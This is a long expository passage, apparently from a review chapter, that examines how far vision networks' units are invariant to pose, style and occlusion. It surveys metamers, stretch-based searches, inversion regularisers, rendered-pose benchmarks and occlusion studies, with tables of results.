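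A comparison of two modified AlexNets supports the same conclusion. One blurred its signals slightly before discarding values, to avoid distortions from coarse sampling. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much better, mainly those from the middle layers. Something in adversarial training besides robustness itself seems to make metamers more recognisable, and Feather and colleagues don't claim to know what it is.

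### Matching several networks at once

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the others. Other networks generally failed to classify metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, and did better on those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. The other networks' failures are stronger evidence of idiosyncrasy than human failure alone, because people and networks differ in many ways, whereas two networks trained on ImageNet have learned the same task from the same photographs. Their better performance on metamers from adversarially trained networks also suggests that adversarial training removes idiosyncratic equivalences rather than replacing them with new ones, which we wouldn't expect other networks to recognise.

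If each network has its own excess equivalences, requiring an image to match several networks should eliminate most of them. The search then looks for images in the overlap

$$E_1(x)\cap E_2(x)\cap\dots\cap E_n(x)$$

where *E<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the set of images whose code in network *i* nearly matches that of the photograph *x*. Static that happens to match ResNet50's code will rarely match AlexNet's as well.

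Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, searched for metamers that match several networks. Their search takes ten steps to improve the match with one network, then ten for the next, and cycles through the networks for 40,000 steps. They matched codes about 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network. Late metamers from VGG19 alone, or from a single vision transformer, were unrecognisable, but those from a group of four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet18) showed recognisable objects.

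The evaluation used about 25 other networks and no human participants. Lukas and colleagues counted how often these networks assigned a metamer to the same class as the generating network did. The averages were 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late ones, whereas late metamers in most of their previous experiments had stayed below 20%. This is a considerable improvement, although 42% is far from reliable recognition. The comparison is also imperfect, because VGG19 is not one of the four networks in the group. Using a single ResNet50 in the same procedure would have made it easier to attribute the gain to the number of networks.

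Groups of transformers did worse. Images from standard transformers didn't look natural, and other networks couldn't recognise them. Images from robust transformers looked remarkably natural, but other networks often misclassified them. So sharing the task doesn't guarantee that the overlap contains only recognisable images, and other networks can't always replace human judges.

Requiring agreement across an ensemble of networks makes images like the scrambled geese easier to interpret because it excludes much of the variation that any one network tolerates. The cleaned-up image is therefore better evidence of what the networks have in common, but weaker evidence of the full equivalence set of the goose unit in any one of them.

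### Stretching the image while holding the response

A metamer matches a whole code, and the search has no reason to move far from the photograph, except that it starts far away. The method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, changes both of these features. It holds the response of a single unit and pushes the image as far as possible from a reference image. For a unit *f* and a reference *x*\*, it tries to minimise two quantities at once:

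$$-\|h_k(x)-h_k(x^*)\| \quad\text{and}\quad |f(x)-f(x^*)|$$

The code *h<sub>k</sub>* can be the pixels or come from any layer *k* below the unit. Minimising the first quantity increases the distance from the reference (the stretch), while minimising the second keeps the response close to the reference response (the squeeze).

The method searches for images with an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't use gradients. Each image comes from a list of 4,096 numbers fed to an image generator, one of the networks that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained in 2016 to reconstruct photographs sharply from their codes. In each of up to 500 rounds, the algorithm tries 50 lists, ranks the resulting images and uses the best 30% to produce the next 50 lists. It ranks images on two goals, a greater distance and a closer response. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one.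 For example, neither an image at distance 250 whose response is off by 8 nor one at distance 200 that is off by 5 beats the other, but both beat an image at distance 180 that is off by 9. Among images that don't beat each other, the one with the closer response ranks higher.

The main experiment used 77 class units of a robust ResNet50. The reference for each unit was an image that the same generator had evolved to excite it as strongly as possible. Ten searches from different random starts then increased the pixel distance from the reference. On average, the response fell by 34% ± 11% and the distance reached 271 ± 32.

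A distance of 271 is equivalent to changing every colour value by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, since an all-black image and an all-white one of this size are 388 apart. Two photographs from the same ImageNet category are only about 143 apart. The stretched images were also farther from the reference than rotated, shifted or rescaled versions were, but they reduced the response less than the most extreme of those versions did.

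Stretching the pixels mostly altered luminance and contrast, stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer tended to alter the viewpoint or add more copies of the object. The team describes these labels as approximate. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell from an image which of the three had been stretched. It was right more than 80% of the time for the robust network and almost always for a standard one, whereas guessing would be right 33% of the time. The three sets of images therefore differ systematically, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that "viewpoint" is the right name for the difference.

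The dependence on the layer follows partly from the reward. The quickest way to increase pixel distance is to make bright areas dark and dark areas bright, whereas turning a cup leaves many pixels nearly unchanged. Even if a unit tolerated rotation better than changes in brightness, pixel stretching would probably still return images that differ in brightness. Someone who looked only at those images might conclude that the unit is invariant to luminance and miss its tolerance for viewpoint.

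The deep-layer images are some of the better evidence for the original claim about pose, because they come from class units and the viewpoint changed during a search that tried to hold the response steady. The extra copies are harder to dismiss here than in activation maximisation, since the search penalises responses above the reference as well as below it. An extra head could still help by making up for a shortfall, so the copies may not be neutral.

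### Is a response one third lower still invariant?

A 34% loss is hard to accept as "nearly the same" under the definition *f*(*Tx*) ≈ *f*(*x*), and Cadena and colleagues' 90% threshold would easily exclude it. The hypothetical Unit A failed the hiding test because it lost a third of its response, but it would pass by the standard of Stretch-and-Squeeze.

However, the loss might look smaller against a different reference. The reference here is an image evolved to excite the unit, and it can excite the unit more than any photograph does. The search stops early once 90% of its current images excite the unit at least as strongly as the best of 1.2 million training photographs. Suppose the best photograph scores 30 and the reference 42. A stretched image that scores 28 has lost a third of the reference response but still reaches 93% of the best photograph's.

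Real units behaved somewhat like this. With pixel stretching, 63% of the searches on the robust network ran out of rounds before they met the stopping rule, though these still reached an average of 85% of the best photograph's response. With deep-layer stretching, only 22% ran out. The 34% figure applies only to stretched pixels, so the case for calling units "invariant" to changes that look like a new viewpoint is stronger than that figure suggests.

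The team also notes that most of the stretched images excited their unit strongly enough to rank in the top 0.1% of natural images. This is less impressive than it sounds, because ImageNet has a thousand classes. The top 0.1% is therefore about as many photographs as one class contains, and any decent picture of the right object ought to reach that level. The unit responds to the stretched images as it does to members of its class, which is good enough for recognition. "Tolerant" would describe the result better than "invariant", ideally with the percentage and the reference set stated.

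### Opposite trends in robust and standard networks

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* tested whether people recognise the stretched images, using ten reference photographs from each of 12 categories, including goldfish, grand piano and cup. Twenty-five people saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by a short blank and a noise mask, and chose one of the 12 categories. Each person judged 540 images, including the original photographs and images evolved for maximum excitation. People categorised the robust network's maximally exciting images about as well as photographs, but the standard network's relatively poorly.

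People also recognised stretched images from the robust network better overall than those from the standard network. For the robust network, accuracy was highest when the search had stretched the pixels, lower for the middle layer and lowest for the deep layer. But for the standard network, accuracy was highest for the deep layer and did not differ significantly between the pixels and the middle layer. The advantage of robust training therefore shrank with depth, most of all for the changes that look like pose.

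Six other robust networks took the same test, along with six standard ones. The robust judges agreed with people more consistently. The team also made metamers of the same photographs with the code of Feather and colleagues, so the two methods can be compared on the percentage that the robust judges recognised:

| Images from | Pixels | Middle layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, metamers | 98.9 | 88.3 | 12.1 |
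| Robust network, metamers | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Standard network, stretched | 22.4 | 25.6 | 63.6 |
| Robust network, stretched | 93.6 | 85.7 | 88.8 |

As the chosen layer of the standard network gets deeper, metamers become less recognisable and stretched images become more recognisable. The two methods use the chosen layer in opposite ways. A pixel metamer has to match the photograph's pixels, so it is practically a copy, while a pixel-stretched image has to differ from them as much as possible. When metamers are matched in the deep layer, the search doesn't constrain the pixels directly, so they can be filled with noise. The generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze was trained on photographs and rarely produces noise, which probably accounts for some of the gap between 12% and 64%.

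In the deep layer of the standard network, the metamers behind the 12% lay at an average distance of 357 from their reference photographs, almost as far apart as two photographs of the same category (385). For the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. By this measure the standard network's deep metamers hardly matched the code, which looks more like a failed search than an equivalence. The 12% therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the 2023 experiments. This problem doesn't undermine those experiments, because Feather and colleagues checked each match and found correlations close to 1.

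Recognisability depends on the network's architecture and training as well as on the layer stretched. The decline with depth appeared in a robust ResNet50 trained to resist perturbations with a limited total size. For a version trained against perturbations with a limited size at every pixel, similarly trained judges recognised the images at least as well when the stretching was deep. In vision transformers, pixel stretching produced poorly recognisable images, while stretching in the middle and deep layers produced images that were more recognisable, and similarly so.

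A stretched image keeps only one of the thousand class scores fixed, so another unit may respond even more strongly, and a person who names that unit's object may be giving a reasonable answer. Failure to recognise a stretched image is therefore a milder criticism of the network than failure to recognise a metamer of the class scores, for which all thousand scores have to match.

### How much the start and the regulariser decide

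Whether equivalent images look recognisable also depends on how the search chooses among them. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why earlier researchers had disagreed about deep layers. One study they discuss, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), found that robust networks, unlike standard ones, have human-like codes even in later layers.

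Nanda and colleagues inverted each network's second-to-last layer from random noise, at first with no natural-image prior. They then showed people the result beside the photograph it was supposed to match and the noise it had started from, and asked which of the two it resembled more. People chose the photograph 0%, 0% and 5% of the time for three standard ImageNet networks, and between 93% and 99.5% of the time for robust versions of the same networks.

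These figures also show how much the result depends on the random start. An inversion of a standard network still looks like its starting noise, so two starts give two different patches of noise. Inversions of a robust network move towards the photograph from any start, so they should look much more alike. The variety among a standard network's inversions may therefore come largely from the starts themselves. This is a reason to interpret Mahendran and Vedaldi's four wheels cautiously, even though their penalties had removed the visible noise.

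Nanda and colleagues report that the choice of starting image hardly affected their alignment scores. The resulting images could still depend heavily on the start, because if every result looks like the noise it started from, the score is zero whatever the noise.

Robust training didn't always produce inversions that people could recognise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, people chose the target for 96% of the inversions from a robust ResNet18, but for only 39% of those from a robust VGG16, although the two networks were about equally robust. The test is also rather easy to pass, because a picture of scattered goose parts would surely look more like a goose than like coloured noise.

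Earlier studies disagreed mainly because of their choice of regulariser, the penalty term in the search. Nanda and colleagues compared using no regulariser with using two kinds. The first, which they call human-leaning, combined smoothing with other techniques that make images easier to understand. They place Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties in this category. The second, an adversarial regulariser, rewarded images for looking as different from the photograph as possible while still matching its code.

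It would have taken a lot of people to judge all of these images, so Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on trained networks and human similarity ratings. The table gives the percentage of inversions that LPIPS placed closer to the photograph than to the starting noise:

| Network | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
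| Robust ResNet50, ImageNet | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Standard VGG16, ImageNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robust VGG16, ImageNet | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
| Robust VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |

The most striking case is the robust VGG16 on CIFAR-10, which appears to share almost nothing with human vision when no regulariser is used and quite a lot when a human-leaning one is used, although its weights are the same. Nanda and colleagues conclude that human-leaning regularisers lead to overestimates of alignment. This fits the results for the CIFAR-10 networks and the standard ResNets, but not those for the robust networks on ImageNet, where the regulariser made little difference or slightly lowered the score.

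LPIPS is also a stricter measure than human judgement. It placed only about half of the robust ResNet50's unregularised inversions closer to the photograph, while people did so for 99.5%. LPIPS scores are therefore better for comparing regularisers than for estimating what a person would recognise.

The adversarial column needs particular caution because the search used LPIPS both to push images away from the photograph and to score them afterwards. Low scores were therefore expected, and some may reflect weaknesses in LPIPS rather than differences people would see. The example images look nothing like their targets, even for robust networks, so the equivalence sets probably contain strange images that an ordinary search doesn't reach. But the surveys covered only unregularised inversions, and nobody has measured how often people would fail to recognise the adversarial ones.

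## Tests that turn the object or change its style

In all the methods so far, a search or a trained network determines how the images differ. In a direct test, the experimenter chooses the change, such as a turn of 30 degrees, so no search can get stuck and no prior can favour some pictures over others. The result depends instead on the experimenter's choice of objects, changes and measure of success.

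### How often a unit keeps firing

In 2009, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a direct test of single units, with the score *S* = *L*/*G*. *L* is how often a unit's output exceeds its threshold on changed versions of the inputs that activate it most strongly, and *G* is how often it does so on random inputs.

Suppose we test two units on 200 random inputs and on 20 changed versions of the inputs that activate each one most strongly. The first fires on 2 of the random inputs and 12 of the changed ones, so *L* = 0.6, *G* = 0.01 and *S* = 60. The second fires on 100 of the random inputs and all 20 changed ones, so *L* = 1, *G* = 0.5 and *S* = 2. The second unit is steadier, but mostly because it fires on half of all inputs. Since *L* can't exceed 1, *S* can't exceed 1/*G*, however steady the unit is.

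Goodfellow and colleagues applied the test to a two-layer convolutional network with built-in pooling. On videos of objects turning in depth, the score rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, and for shifts it rose from 15.2 to 23.0. The score for turning in depth rose the most but was still the lowest of the four changes they tried. With thresholds set for a 1% firing rate, a score of 19.3 means the units kept firing on only about a fifth of the changed frames.

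The threshold also hides partial losses. If a unit's threshold is 5 and its best image produces a response of 30, the unit still counts as firing when a turned version produces 6, although the response has fallen by 80%. Cadena and colleagues' 90% standard would reject that unit. The score measures whether a unit still fires for its feature, which is a weaker property than *f*(*Tx*) ≈ *f*(*x*). *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) proposes further measures based on a network's internal outputs.

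Selectivity is still easy to overlook when measuring invariance. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Their robustness score combines several measures of how little a model's answers change when an object moves, turns or changes size. For turned objects, Phi3-Vision scored a perfect 100 but named the object correctly only 1.8% of the time. Guessing among the 90 classes would be right 1.1% of the time. The robustness score has no equivalent of *G* to account for selectivity, so a model can score highly by being consistently wrong.

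### Rendered objects in random poses

3D models let researchers test a network on views of an object that a single photograph can't show. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic (20 vehicles and 10 street items such as traffic lights). They rendered these objects against plain grey and showed the images to Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network labelled 83% of the images correctly when the objects were shown in views common in photographs. When the researchers chose the three rotation angles, the position in the frame and the distance at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object.

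That figure is often quoted as if it were about rotation alone. Many of the random poses also put the object far from the camera, and the correct answers came disproportionately from objects close to it. A second experiment separates the variables. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one variable at a time to random values:

| Variable changed | Failure rate | Smallest change that caused a failure |
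|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw (turning, as on a turntable) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

All values are medians over the objects. Rotation alone or distance alone is clearly enough to make the network fail. Position matters less, which fits the idea that convolution and pooling make networks fairly tolerant of shifts.

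AlexNet, one of the networks behind the scrambled geese, did even worse than Inception-v3, misclassifying 99.67% of random poses for the median object. Alcorn and colleagues then trained an AlexNet on ImageNet together with misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error on those objects fell to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects left out of training. The network had mostly learned what those 30 objects look like from all sides, and its tolerance to pose hardly carried over to new ones.

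Tests that record only labels measure which unit responds most strongly, not how much each unit's response changes. Suppose the jeep unit outputs 20 for an upright jeep and 19 for a turned one, while the tractor unit rises from 10 to 21. The label changes to "tractor", although the jeep unit's output has fallen by only 5%. The jeep unit could also drop from 20 to 8, and the label would stay correct as long as every other unit stayed below 8.

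Still, it seems unlikely that the correct unit's activation stayed steady while another unit's exceeded it in more than 99% of poses. Inception-v3's typical confidence in its label was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, so it rarely favored a single wrong label strongly. Recording the raw outputs would settle this and take no extra work.

### Larger collections, and people

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) reports a more controlled test of 38 newer networks. Abbas and Deny turned 17 objects around one axis at a time, at a fixed size, on three backgrounds. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. Beyond 10 degrees, accuracy fell by 29.5% on average. It fell by 14.5% for the best network, an EfficientNet trained on 300 million images,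 and by 45.5% for the worst. All the networks did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees in depth.

The starting pose probably explains why this result differs from the earlier finding that turns of 8 to 10 degrees can change the label. Abbas and Deny started from upright poses, in the middle of the range that networks recognize. Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that happened to be classified correctly, and many of these must have been near the edge of that range. A figure for rotation tolerance therefore means little without the starting pose.

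A network that tolerates one kind of rotation may also not tolerate another. The EfficientNet had been trained on images that included rotated ones, and it did very well when the whole picture rotated, background included. It did less well when only the object rotated within the picture, and worse again when the object turned in depth. Combined changes were harder still. Abbas and Deny found that they could predict most networks' accuracy after both rotation and rescaling by multiplying the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time after rotation and 70% after rescaling should be right about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time after both. Separate tests of rotation and scale therefore overstate how well a network handles pose as a whole.

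The drop was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny used frames from videos that people made by walking around everyday things, and accuracy was only 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. These videos cover a limited range of views, since someone walking around a bench sees it from every side but never from below. The claim that networks tolerate changes of viewpoint is fairly well supported for the views that cameras usually capture.

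Some poses would fool anyone. When a hammerhead shark turns so that its head is out of sight, calling it another kind of shark is a reasonable mistake. To find out how much of the difficulty is in the images, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave the same test to people and machines. They rendered 51 objects without a background, upright and turned, and offered two labels for each image. The wrong label was usually the one that an EfficientNet found most tempting. For the five ordinary vision networks, the answer was whichever of the two class units had the higher output, so this test comes closer than most to the units themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 50%:

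| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The image selection is somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the turned images were ones that the EfficientNet had got wrong. On the rest, the gap is smaller but remains, with the five networks averaging 80% and people close to perfect.

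People needed time to do this well. After 40 milliseconds they were about as inaccurate as the networks, though they made different mistakes. Perhaps the first, fast response of human vision isn't very tolerant of pose either, and later processing makes up for it. If so, invariance to arbitrary rotations may be too much to expect of a single class unit, since human vision doesn't achieve it in one pass.

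The three vision-language models in the table date from 2024, and newer versions have replaced them. The Gemini result shows that a machine can match people on this test, but it is weak evidence about whether units are invariant. A vision-language model receives both labels and can use them to reinterpret the picture, so it may answer correctly even if its internal code changes a lot when the object turns.

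All of these rendered tests turn rigid models, without folding a neck or moving a leg. They therefore don't contradict the most convincing result in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions, which was the small variation in the position of a spoonbill's legs.

### Asking a model how far something has turned

Current models have trouble identifying how an image has been rotated, but this may not mean that their representations ignore rotation. *RotBench* (2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on this task. In a set of 50 images, both models were correct in every orientation for only 5. Both models failed at all three of 90, 180 and 270 degrees for only 4, so most of the errors depended on the particular rotation or model.

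*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) asked models and people for the angle by which an object had turned. Three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees 92% to almost 100% of the time. People also found the task difficult and got 56.5% right, but most of their wrong answers were close, such as 45 degrees for a 30-degree turn.

The most informative experiment in that paper removed the image. The models still gave one of the same three angles at least 97.5% of the time, so this bias comes largely from the language side. With the image present, they were right 22% to 25% of the time, against 11% by chance, so some information about the angle was getting through, but the models used it poorly. A wrong answer about pose therefore doesn't show that the visual code has lost the pose. Testing that requires examining the code directly.

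### Codes that keep the pose

*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tests whether image codes depend on pose in 31 vision transformers from 10 families, which differ in how they were trained. Each of 125 objects has 162 rendered views at known orientations. The test takes one more picture of the object and ranks the views by how similar their codes are to the picture's. It scores each view by matching every patch of the picture with the most similar patch of the view and averaging the similarities. If the codes didn't depend on pose, all the views would score about the same and the ranking would be close to random.

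On average, 7.7% of the five top-ranked views were more than 90 degrees off when the picture was a render, and 44% when it was a real photograph, where lighting, background and clutter also change. Two orientations chosen at random are more than 90 degrees apart about 82% of the time (less for symmetrical objects, which look the same from several directions). The codes therefore keep a good deal of information about pose, though it is much harder to recover when the picture is a photograph.

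Some of this would be true of almost any code, because two views 10 degrees apart show nearly the same surfaces. Comparing layers and training methods is more informative. With renders, 22 of the 31 models did best about 45% of the way through the network, and the last layer was almost never the best. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that intermediate layers were better than final ones at comparing rotated shapes. Later layers seem to discard some information about pose, or at least make it less prominent.

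Even networks trained only to name objects keep some information about pose. *PoseBench* grades each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. On renders, the last layers of two families of these classifiers scored 0.84 and 0.88, compared with 0.93 for DINOv2, a family trained without labels. These scores include a refinement step that smooths each view's similarity over views with neighbouring orientations. So learning to classify doesn't force a network to discard pose information, and the general claim that deep representations are invariant to pose is false for these networks.

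The class unit may still be invariant to pose. For example, a code could consist of two numbers, the first for how goose-like the image is and the second for which way the goose faces. A goose facing left, front and right gives (10, −3), (10, 0) and (10, 3). A goose unit with weights (2, 0.3) outputs 19.1, 20 and 20.9, which most people would accept as invariant. Another unit with weights (0, 1) outputs the direction exactly. *PoseBench* would find a lot of pose information in this code, although a test of the goose unit alone would find very little.

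For the same reason, *PoseBench* can't show whether real class units ignore pose. It uses the codes of image patches and leaves out the separate summary code that many transformers use for classification. Class units could tolerate turning, but inferring from this that they do would repeat the mistake of the 2016 inference in another form. The results on rendered objects in unusual poses suggest that they often don't tolerate large turns.

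Retaining pose information can even interfere with recognising an object. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) describes a test in which people and networks had to find the object that didn't match the others. On a normalised scale, people scored 78.9%, while DINOv2-Large, from a family of networks that retain pose very well, scored only 28.5%. VGGT, a network that uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage and learned from several views of the same scene, scored 83.0%. One plausible explanation is that DINOv2's codes for two views of one object differ too much for a simple comparison to match them, and that VGGT learned to relate the views.

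### Changes of style

Style is harder to test than rotation because it has no natural unit like the degree. The best-known test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, avoids this problem by using images whose shape and texture come from different objects, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

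This is good evidence that people and those networks weigh shape and texture differently. As a test of invariance, it has the same weakness as the tests that record labels. Suppose the cat unit outputs 20 for an ordinary cat and 18 for the cat with elephant skin, while the elephant unit outputs 22. The network labels the image "elephant", which counts as a preference for texture, even though the cat unit has kept 90% of its response. Because a conflict image always adds evidence for a rival class, a test of the cat unit's tolerance would need to replace the fur with a texture that belongs to no class and measure the unit's raw score.

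The finding has held up in part. Abbas and Deny cite a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues in which very large networks were approaching human performance on 17 kinds of image distortion. Most of these distortions change texture but not overall structure, so Abbas and Deny studied pose instead. Ollikka and colleagues still saw signs of the preference for texture in the networks' errors. All five vision networks mistook a turned stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, whereas most people recognised the stretcher even after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. But Ollikka and colleagues point out that properly separating the effects of texture and structure would require changing a 3D object's texture independently of its structure. A renderer can do this while holding the pose fixed, which isn't possible with photographs and drawings of different animals.

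The most striking tolerance of style is in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that some of its units respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of the same subject. Goodfellow and colleagues mention similar neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which respond to pictures of Halle Berry from different angles and to her written name.

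A written name has no shape, colour or texture in common with a photograph, so a unit that responds to both can't be matching a visual template, and its tolerance arguably extends beyond style. But invariance in the sense used here requires the unit to respond equally to all three, not just to respond to each. The CLIP unit might add up separate detectors for the face and the word, just as the car unit might combine a front-view detector with a side-view detector. There is no obvious series of images between a face and a name on which to test this. Goodfellow and colleagues caution that the human neurons might turn out to respond to other things too if tested with a larger set of images, and the same caution applies to CLIP.

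Units of this kind also provide little evidence about AlexNet's goose unit. CLIP's training on captions rewarded connecting words with pictures much more than training only on ImageNet's labels does.

### Changes nobody thought to try

The direct tests can measure the range over which a unit keeps responding, which the scrambled geese and the four wheels can't. A researcher who turns a jeep in steps of 10 degrees can report the angle at which the response falls below 90%, and others can repeat the measurement.

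However, a direct test finds only the tolerances that somebody decided to test. Searches have found others that few people would have guessed. Feather and colleagues' metamers showed that standard networks can respond in nearly the same way to a photograph and to something like static, a substitution that nobody studying pose would have thought to try. Searches also showed that a mouse neuron can need an exact pattern in one part of its receptive field but respond to any crop of a texture in the other.

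Direct tests can't cover every combination of even the variables they change. Rotating one object about three axes in steps of 10 degrees gives 36³ = 46,656 settings. Testing each at ten sizes brings the total to nearly half a million, without counting changes in position or colour. Combined changes do more damage than single ones, so it isn't safe to test each variable only on its own. Experimenters therefore test a sample of the settings, much as the searches do.

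The two approaches can be combined, as Alcorn and colleagues did for a different purpose. They searched over the six numbers that set an object's position and rotation, looking for poses that made Inception-v3 misclassify the object as a particular class. Their better search method succeeded in 92% of runs for the median case. A search over 150,528 pixel values can return a jumble of parts. A pose search can also get stuck, but it always returns a real view of a whole object.

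The same search could also run in the opposite direction, looking for poses that are as far apart as possible while the goose unit stays above 90% of its best response, as Cadena and colleagues did with images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* did part of this by comparing its stretched images with rotated, shifted and rescaled ones. A search over the poses of a jointed 3D goose would test invariance to pose far more directly than a scrambled picture does.

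## Tests that hide or rearrange parts of the object

Covering part of an object tests the 2016 claim about occlusion more directly than any synthesised picture does. The claim could be about hiding, sufficiency or arrangement, and each meaning needs its own test. Researchers have run such tests on AlexNet, VGG-16 (which Mahendran and Vedaldi call VGG-VD-16) and newer networks.

### Covering part of the object

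Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, used 500 pictures of vehicles, each with two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, pasted over the vehicle. In 77% of the pictures, these objects hid between 60% and 80% of it. The networks had learned from ImageNet and then from about 4,000 unobstructed pictures of the same five kinds of vehicle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 20%:

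| Viewer | Nothing hidden | Mostly 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 54.0 |
| VGG-16 | 94.7 | 62.6 |
| People | not tested | 93.3 |

The figure for people is on the high side because Zhu and colleagues discarded 5,359 of about 25,000 answers. People typed their answers without seeing a list of options, and the discarded ones fitted either none of the five kinds or more than one. Counting them all as wrong would lower people's accuracy to about 73%, which is still better than VGG-16's.

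VGG-16's accuracy fell by 32 points when the vehicles were covered. A label can change only if some class unit's output changes, so at least one class unit responded differently for roughly a third of the pictures or more. This is hard to reconcile with high invariance to occlusion, at least when the occluder is a real object that hides most of the vehicle.

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, criticize this test for covering only vehicles, using unrealistic combinations of objects and relying on old networks. They took 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object from videos with natural occlusion, and sorted them by whether none, up to half or more than half of the object was hidden. Newer convolutional networks did better than older ones. Transformers did better still, and were only modestly less accurate than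 the twenty people tested.

Fences and leaves remained especially hard for convolutional networks, even though a fence can leave some of every part visible. Fences are plausibly hard because they break up the small shapes that identify a part, so an occluder's effect doesn't depend only on how much of the object it hides.

In another benchmark, OccludedPASCAL3D+, occluders hide 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the object. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) used it to test a method for estimating an object's orientation. The method matched or nearly matched its competitors until more than 60% of the object was hidden, then fell behind. The paper attributes the method's robustness partly to training on images with random patches covered. Training on occluded images can therefore produce tolerance to occlusion, but an ordinary network trained on ImageNet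 gets such training only when objects in its photographs happen to be occluded.

### Blank patches and real objects

Blank patches are easier to add to a photograph than real objects. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 squares and set randomly chosen squares to zero. With half the squares blanked, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the photographs correctly, the rate expected from guessing among a thousand classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. DeiT-B, a larger version, classified 37% correctly even with 90% of the squares blanked.

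The design probably helped the transformers. They divide their input into the same 16-pixel squares, so each of their patches was either intact or completely blank. A convolutional filter slides across the image and crosses the edges of blank squares almost everywhere. ResNet-50's collapse therefore reflects both the loss of the object and the addition of hundreds of artificial edges. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* describes a way to reduce the effect of the edges by hiding parts of the image with round blobs whose borders fade gradually.

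Zhu and colleagues explain that a real occluder can activate misleading units, such as those that respond to fur when a cat is in front of a car, whereas a plain mask activates few. They also tried adding a Hopfield network to AlexNet. This kind of memory stores patterns and pulls a damaged pattern towards a stored one. It raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain masks hid the objects, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% with real occluders, where misleading signals must be removed as well as missing ones restored.

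*OASIC (2026)*, a method for classifying heavily occluded images, supports this distinction. Textured occluders reduced accuracy far more than uniform grey ones, so the method locates the occluder and paints it grey.

Even when an occluder is plain, its colour can affect recognition. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew horizontal bars over 80 photographs. The bars were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. The older convolutional networks did worst with black bars and best with scene-coloured ones. Two of the three transformers did worst with scene-coloured bars, though the differences were small.

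People judged whether the occluded picture and an unobstructed one shown just after it contained the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time with no bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. Among the three bar colours, only the difference between black and scene-coloured was statistically significant. The study used 80 photographs, so it can't establish much about particular networks, but it is a good reason not to treat black as a neutral way to remove part of a picture.

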